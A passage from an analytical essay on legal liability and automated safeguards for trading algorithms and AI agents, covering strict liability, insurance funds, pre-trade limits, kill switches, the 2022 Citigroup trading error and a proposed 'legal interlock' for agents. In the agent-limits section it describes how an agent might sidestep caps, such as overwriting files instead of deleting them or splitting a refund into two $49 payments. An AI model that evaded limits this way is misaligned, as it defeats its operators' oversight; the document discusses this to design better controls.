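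The test is easier to satisfy when the alternative design is a simple control. The customer with the deleted photographs could propose a recycle bin that keeps files for 30 days. If she objected instead to how the agent had learned to interpret instructions, her expert might have to train a different model and show that it would have avoided the mistake and been just as useful. California law is more generous to plaintiffs, who can rely on what ordinary consumers expect of a product, or can show that the design caused their injury and leave the manufacturer to justify the design.

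American courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed a product liability claim against the company behind Character.AI, whose chatbots a 14-year-old boy had used before his suicide. She treated the app as a product where the claim concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas or expressions in its conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Her distinction should pose little difficulty for someone whose files were deleted by an AI agent, because deleting files doesn't express an idea.

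Legislators have proposed clearer rules. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products under federal law. A Rhode Island bill from the same year would have made developers of large AI models strictly liable to outsiders for a model's conduct if the same conduct by a person would be negligent or an intentional wrong. Courts would not have examined how careful the developer had been.

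### Companies that cannot pay

Yadav objects that strict liability also encourages a trading firm to take risks when its losses could be larger than it can pay. If a cautious strategy could ruin the firm just as a risky one could, she argues, the firm has little reason to be cautious.

Suppose a firm owns $10 million. A simple strategy earns it $1 million a year and does almost no harm. A complex one earns $3 million but has a 2% chance each year of doing $500 million of damage, which averages $10 million a year. The firm can't pay more than it owns, so it expects to pay only $200,000 a year and chooses the complex strategy.

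The firm's assets also cap what it pays under negligence, but the two rules can still give it different incentives to take care. Suppose the firm could halve the risk with a check that costs $150,000 a year. Under strict liability, the check reduces the damages it expects to pay by only $100,000, so it does without. Under negligence, a firm with the check has taken reasonable care and owes nothing, so the check saves it the whole $200,000 it would otherwise expect to pay and is worth buying. For firms with little money, strict liability can therefore produce less care than negligence, at least if courts would recognise that the check was necessary.

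Yadav also contrasts trading firms with a toy manufacturer that knows that about 5% of its toys will be defective. The manufacturer can estimate its future liability and set money aside, while a trading firm can't predict how far an error will spread. This difference is a fair criticism of the idea that strict liability leads firms to choose exactly the right level of risk, but it is a weaker reason to leave the loss with investors, who know even less about the firm's program.

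### Deterring useful machines

Strict liability might also discourage systems that do more good than harm. The drone company gave up its quiet routes because each flight earned $5 and cost $7. If customers valued each flight at $3 more than they paid, the flights would have been worthwhile, and the company could have raised its price by $3. But it can't charge strangers for benefits such as fewer delivery vans on the road, so it might still make too few flights.

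The distortion is worse when a machine competes with people who are liable only for negligence. Suppose human drivers do $10 of damage per journey on average and pay for the $6 that results from carelessness. If an automated car does $7 of damage and its manufacturer pays for all of it, the safer car has the larger liability bill. A legislature could correct this by making the owners of ordinary cars strictly liable too, as Germany already largely does.

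### Harm without a known cause

Even when a claimant doesn't have to prove fault, they must still show who caused the harm. In October 2014 the price of US government bonds swung suddenly, and Yadav reports that an official investigation found only possible contributing factors. An investor who lost money that day could not have named a defendant under any standard of liability. The EU's presumptions would not have helped the investor identify the responsible program among hundreds, because they only link a particular product to the harm.

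When one program causes a problem, others may make it worse. Yadav describes a faulty Goldman Sachs program that bought about 800,000 option contracts in 17 minutes. Other traders kept dealing with it although the volume was plainly abnormal, and the exchanges cancelled the trades. If those traders were strictly liable when their programs kept trading, they would have a reason to withdraw at the first sign of trouble, and a market can collapse if everyone withdraws.

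### Insurance and a shared fund

Compulsory insurance addresses insolvency by making a firm face the full cost of harm that it could never pay for on its own. An insurer that could estimate the risk of the complex trading strategy would charge at least $10 million a year to cover it, so the firm would give up a strategy that earned only $3 million. An insurer can also require precautions, such as an order cap, before it sells a policy.

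Britain has applied this idea to self-driving cars. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car on the official list causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the injured person without waiting for the companies to resolve any dispute about the software. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. For ordinary accidents involving uninsured drivers, British insurers jointly fund a body that compensates the victims.

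AI is harder to insure than cars because thousands of companies may use the same model. One faulty update could produce thousands of claims on the same day, whereas car accidents mostly happen independently. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional wording that excludes harm from generative AI. A law requiring insurance that nobody would sell would effectively ban the systems it covered.

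The EU's new directive doesn't require insurance, but it allows member states to compensate people through a fund when the liable companies are insolvent or no longer exist, preferably without using public money.

Yadav proposes a "Market Disruption Fund" for financial markets, to which all exchanges would contribute. Exchanges would be liable when a trader that disrupted the market could not pay for the damage. An investor would claim from the fund, which would then try to recover the money from the trader. If a trader with $10 million caused $500 million of losses, the fund would have to cover the remaining $490 million.

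Yadav thinks strict liability suits traders badly but leans towards it for exchanges, because they see the orders first and can halt trading. Exchanges also earn fees from the most active traders, which gives them an incentive to be lenient that liability would counteract. Because an error can spread from one exchange to another, a shared fund would also encourage exchanges to put pressure on a careless competitor.

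She acknowledges that exchanges would pass the cost on in higher fees, and that traders might take more risks if somebody else covered the losses. An exchange could limit this risk-taking by charging riskier traders more, but it would need to estimate how much damage each program could do, and she thinks traders themselves can't reliably estimate that.

The fund would also need a definition of loss. When prices collapse and recover within minutes, much of what one trader loses another gains. If an investor sells a $100 share for $40 and the buyer keeps it, the fund would pay the investor $60 while the buyer kept a $60 gain. Cancelling the trade would compensate the investor at no cost to the fund, so the fund would be most useful for losses from trades that exchanges discover too late to cancel.

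## Limits and stops that work without waiting for a person

A shared fund would help investors only after they had lost money. Financial regulators have put more effort into stopping faulty orders. Because nobody can judge an order in a millisecond, regulators require firms to decide in advance what a program may do and to enforce those limits automatically. An order goes through several of these controls before it becomes a trade.

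### Checks before an order leaves

The US Market Access Rule, SEC Rule 15c3-5, applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange. Some of them used to let customers trade under the broker's identifier without checking the orders first, a practice known as "naked" access. The SEC adopted the rule in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), which illustrates the danger of unchecked orders with a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the firm took two minutes to notice, the program would have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

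If a program sends $6 million of orders a second, a limit of $3 million would stop it after half a second. The limit has to apply to the total, because each order is worth only $6,000 and looks harmless. The rule therefore requires a broker to block orders that would take it or its customer over a pre-set threshold. The broker must also block single orders with an implausible price or size and orders that look like duplicates.

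With limited exceptions, the broker must control these checks itself, so a customer can't loosen them. The broker must review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply. According to the SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), a broker must use automated checks if any electronic system helps to execute the order. A broker that takes an order by telephone, writes it on paper and trades it by hand may check it by hand.

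The rule lets each broker choose its own thresholds, but the SEC's staff expect the broker to be able to show why it chose each figure and how that figure limits its exposure. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* lists failings by brokers, including letting an exchange set their thresholds and keeping no record of what the annual review covered.

### Alerts and kill switches

The European Commission's *General Organisational Requirements* (2016) sets the EU's technical standards for algorithmic trading, which have applied since January 2018. Trading firms must limit the price, value and volume of orders. After a strategy has executed a set number of times, the system must also switch itself off until a designated employee switches it back on. A repetition limit like this would suit a fault like Knight Capital's, whose router kept trading after completing a customer's order.

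While a firm is trading, the responsible trader and an independent risk team must both monitor its programs, and their systems must produce an alert within five seconds of a problem. Exchanges must meet the same limit in their own monitoring, under rules published on EUR-Lex. But an alert only starts the oversight cycle, and five seconds is too long for the fastest failures. At its average rate, Knight's router completed about 7,500 trades in five seconds, and the ultrafast price swings of 2006 to 2011 each ended in less than a third of that time.

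Someone who sees the alert can use a kill switch, a control that immediately halts a system or cancels its pending actions. Under the EU standards, a firm must be able to cancel any or all of its open orders immediately, on every exchange where it trades. It must also be able to identify which program and which trader, trading desk or client is responsible for each order. A kill switch can't undo completed trades, and a person usually has to press it.

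The standards also require automated surveillance for market manipulation that can produce alerts by the start of the next trading day, or by the end of that day if staff do part of the work. A European firm whose trading program had learned on its own to place decoy orders could therefore hardly excuse going three weeks without noticing. The firm remains fully responsible for meeting the standards even if it bought the program from a supplier.

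### Price bands and market-wide halts

An order that passes the firm's own checks can still hit a price limit at the exchange. Since the Flash Crash, American exchanges have kept trades in individual shares within a price band. They calculate the band from the share's average price over the previous five minutes, according to FINRA's *Guardrails for Market Volatility*. In an example from the Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) Plan, a share priced at $25 can trade only between $23.75 and $26.25.

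Suppose heavy selling pushes the lowest asking price down to $23.75. If buyers have not accepted all the offers at that price within 15 seconds, and sellers have not withdrawn the rest, the exchange that lists the share declares a five-minute pause. The band takes effect at once, so it could have prevented the one-cent trades of May 2010, but it would not stop a share from falling 3% in 600 milliseconds.

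Larger falls stop the whole market. According to Webull's *Circuit Breaker*, a fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 halts trading for 15 minutes, unless it happens after 3:25 p.m., and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The halts also apply to off-exchange trading, according to Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020). Falls of 7% halted trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

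| Control | Trigger | Response time | Who must build it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US pre-trade check | An order exceeds a threshold or looks like an error | Before the order reaches the exchange | The broker |
| EU repetition limit | A strategy has executed a set number of times | Immediate | The trading firm |
| EU real-time alert | Signs of disorderly trading | Within five seconds, after which a person must act | The trading firm, and the exchange for its own monitoring |
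| EU kill switch | Usually a person's decision | Immediate once someone uses it | The trading firm |
| US price band | A share's price reaches the edge of the band | Immediate block, then a pause after 15 seconds | The exchanges and FINRA, under a shared plan |
| US market-wide halt | The S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% | As soon as the index reaches the level | The exchanges |

### A duty to build the control

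Under these rules, a regulator can find a firm at fault without identifying anyone who could have reacted in time. The regulator examines whether the firm built the control, set it to trigger at a sensible threshold, tested it and kept it working, all of which people had months to do.

The American rule also makes a human decision easier to find, because a chief executive signs a certificate every year on a known date. If she signed it knowing that a limit could not block any orders, a court could examine her state of mind at that time, even though nobody was thinking about the individual orders.

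But the duty is not strict liability. The Market Access Rule requires only reasonable controls, so a firm has not necessarily broken it whenever a bad order gets through. Nor does complying with the rule settle a private claim. American courts usually treat compliance with a regulation as evidence of reasonable care but not as a complete defence, since the regulation may set only a minimum. An injured trader could argue that the firm's $50 million threshold satisfied the SEC but that a $5 million one would have cost the firm nothing. (He would still face the usual obstacle to recovering purely financial losses.)

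Since the Knight case, the SEC has used the rule against larger firms. In 2015 Goldman Sachs paid $7 million over the faulty options program of 2013. In 2016 Merrill Lynch paid $12.5 million over limits that were too high to be useful. For one stock, it had allowed orders of up to 5 million shares, although only about 79,000 shares traded each day.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

The clearest British example began with a typing error at Citigroup's London trading company on the morning of 2 May 2022. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a trader meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field. The order was therefore for 58 million units of a share index worth more than $7,600 each. The trader checked one figure on the screen, but a data feed had failed, and the system had multiplied the quantity by minus one.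 The screen showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected for a sale.

A pop-up then displayed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some limits were "hard" blocks, which a trader could not override, but most were "soft". The trader overrode all the soft blocks with a single click and confirmed the sale on a final screen that showed a total of about $196 billion.

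| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| What the trader meant to sell | $58 million |
| What the trader entered | $444 billion |
| Orders that did not reach the trading algorithm | $255 billion |
| Orders that the algorithm received | $189 billion |
| Orders that automatic controls suspended during trading | $163 billion |
| Shares sold before the trader cancelled the rest | $1.4 billion |

Automatic controls blocked or suspended about 94% of the order by value. The algorithm also limited the damage by spreading its sales over the day, though nobody had chosen it for that purpose. A European share index still fell by just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

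People did much worse than the machines. The system produced 284 alerts within six seconds of the orders reaching the algorithm. Because of staff leave, the team that normally watched for them had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the pop-up appeared. That desk was telephoning colleagues and reading the news to find out why the market was falling. A second team, whose software had hidden most of the warnings, sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. The trader noticed at 09:07 that something was wrong, but took several attempts to stop the sale and succeeded only at 09:10:30. By then it had lasted almost 14 minutes, at about $100 million a minute.

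The FCA criticised Citigroup most strongly for having no hard limit on the total value of a basket at its London desk, although its New York desk had had one since 2013. The FCA concluded that such a limit would have prevented the incident. Citigroup added one 11 days after the incident. Another control suspended trading in a share when its price moved too far. Citigroup had raised the threshold for that control from 5% to 15% early in the pandemic and had not reviewed it since.

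In May 2024 the FCA fined the company £27,766,200. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of large financial firms, fined it £33,880,000. This was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA. Both fines were reduced by 30% because the company settled early. In its *Final Notice* (2024), the PRA said the failings were more serious because it had repeatedly warned the firm about its controls since 2018, though it accepted that the firm had fixed most of the problems internal reviews had found. It also criticised the firm for testing each system separately and never following an order through all of them.

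The British fines came to roughly $78 million and, unlike Knight's penalty, were larger than the firm's loss on the trades. This partly answers Yadav's doubts about deterrence. Neither regulator had to show that anyone could have caught the error in the first few seconds.

### Where limits and stops fail

A control covers only what its designer foresaw. Citigroup had limited the size of each order in a basket but had put no hard limit on the total. The order did trigger a soft limit of $100 million on the total, but the resulting warning was only that the system could not find the value because market data was missing. The designer of a limit has to decide what should happen when the system can't calculate whether an order exceeds it. Blocking the order is safer, but it would interrupt legitimate trading whenever a data feed failed.

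A stop can also cause a loss. Suppose a program buys $50 million of shares and is about to sell futures to protect the firm against a fall in the market. If the kill switch halts the program between the two trades and the market falls by 2%, the firm loses $1 million. The EU standards partly address this by requiring firms to plan for their remaining positions and to be able to shut a program down without disrupting the market.

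Investors may sell early if they expect a halt to trap them. In January 2016 China introduced a 15-minute halt when its main index fell by 5% and closed the market for the day at 7%. The index hit both levels on the first trading day. Three days later the market closed after less than half an hour, and the authorities suspended the scheme. The two levels were so close that people who could not sell during the first halt had good reason to rush to sell when it ended.

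Stops that are sensible individually can leave a market short of buyers if they happen together. Suppose ten firms each offer to buy 10,000 shares, and each has programmed its software to stop trading if the price falls by 3%. When the price reaches that point, offers to buy 100,000 shares disappear at once. A pause by the exchange is safer in this respect because it stops the sellers as well. Still, pauses in some shares can make others harder to trade. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused trading almost 1,300 times in 471 shares and funds. Traders who could not see the prices of the shares a fund held struggled to work out what the fund was worth, and many withdrew.

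### Limits for AI agents

Trading limits are fairly easy to enforce because every order has a price and a size and passes through a broker on its way to the exchange. Some acts of AI agents are almost as easy to limit. A company can cap the refunds that an agent pays in a day, or limit an agent that manages files to ten deletions a minute. But the company can't use a number like these to tell whether a letter to an investor is false. An agent may also have several ways to reach the same result. If it isn't allowed to delete files, it might overwrite them with blank ones, and if it needs approval for refunds above $50, it might pay two of $49.

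Blycha and colleagues propose something like a pre-trade check for all kinds of acts. A public register would link each agent to a responsible person or company. A legal document, partly in ordinary language and partly in code, would state what the agent was allowed to do. Separate software, which they call a "legal interlock", would compare each act with the document before the act took effect. It could allow the act, deny it, escalate it to a person, or forward it to the system that holds the agent's records. In a transaction between two companies, each would run its own interlock, and the riskiest acts would need approval from several interlocks.

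Clear limits, such as a spending cap or a list of approved suppliers, would run as code that always gives the same answer, so a court could later repeat the check. For vaguer duties, such as not misleading customers, the document would name a human reviewer, an AI model or both as the evaluator.

Suppose the company in the Law Commission's example sends 10,000 investor letters a day and 100 of them are false. An AI evaluator stops 90 of the false letters and, by mistake, 198 (2%) of the accurate ones. An employee who needs two minutes for each letter could review the 288 stopped letters in just under ten hours, whereas checking every letter would take about 42 people. Ten false letters would still go out each day. A second evaluator that caught nine of those ten would leave one, but if both evaluators used the same AI model, they might miss the same letters. Because of this problem, Blycha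 and colleagues would spread the safeguards across different models and organisations.

They also propose a "legal kill switch" that would let the responsible company revoke the agent's authority, cancelling its credentials and those of any agents it had created. Other companies' interlocks would then block these agents, even if the software kept running. This would also help with a legal problem. A company that has presented a human agent as authorised can remain bound to people who don't know it has withdrawn the authority, and letters or emails would be far too slow for software that deals with hundreds of companies at once.

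Blycha and colleagues acknowledge limits to their design. Badly drafted documents could do more harm than good. An agent could mislead customers about prices while staying within its spending cap and dealing only with approved companies. The system would record who approved an act, but it could not ensure that the person had thought about it. It would detect a conflict between two companies' interlocks only afterwards, except for acts that need several approvals. An outsider harmed by the agents would not be a party to any of the documents and would have to rely on ordinary negligence law.

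The system also depends on other companies refusing to deal with unregistered agents. An exchange already accepts orders only from its members, but an AI agent can send an email or publish a web page without anyone's permission. According to an American Banker report that Blycha and colleagues cite, banks have begun to block outside AI agents from customers' accounts, partly because there is no agreed standard for checking what a customer has authorised.

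Nobody has published a field test of the design. Its developers are running simulations on a supercomputer to compare it with existing controls, but they have not yet reported the results. They also have not measured how much delay the interlock adds to each act, which matters because the system is meant to work at the speed of software. They acknowledge that their claims about preventing particular failures still need formal proof.

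Blycha and colleagues describe the closest evidence, research in which Kereopa-Yorke and Praino placed a layer of fixed rules between users and four leading AI models that answered questions about government services. The rules improved every model across about 12,600 responses. But the researchers tested single answers and excluded agents that act on their own, so the results don't show whether such rules could stop a harmful series of actions.

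Simpler controls are more developed. The chipmaker NVIDIA states that its hardware can isolate an agent within milliseconds if the agent tries to leave its permitted environment. This works without determining whether an act is lawful, but it can't stop a harmful act that the environment permits, such as sending a false letter through the email system of the company using the agent.

Without an equivalent of the Market Access Rule, a person harmed by an AI agent would usually have to argue that leaving out a limit was careless. Blycha and colleagues think that, after so many public incidents, no responsible director could approve an agent without some way to limit and revoke its authority. The Hand formula supports this view when the precaution imposes little burden and is known to work. A court could fairly blame a company for not switching on a spending cap that its payment software already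 offered, but hardly for not joining a register whose benefits nobody has measured.
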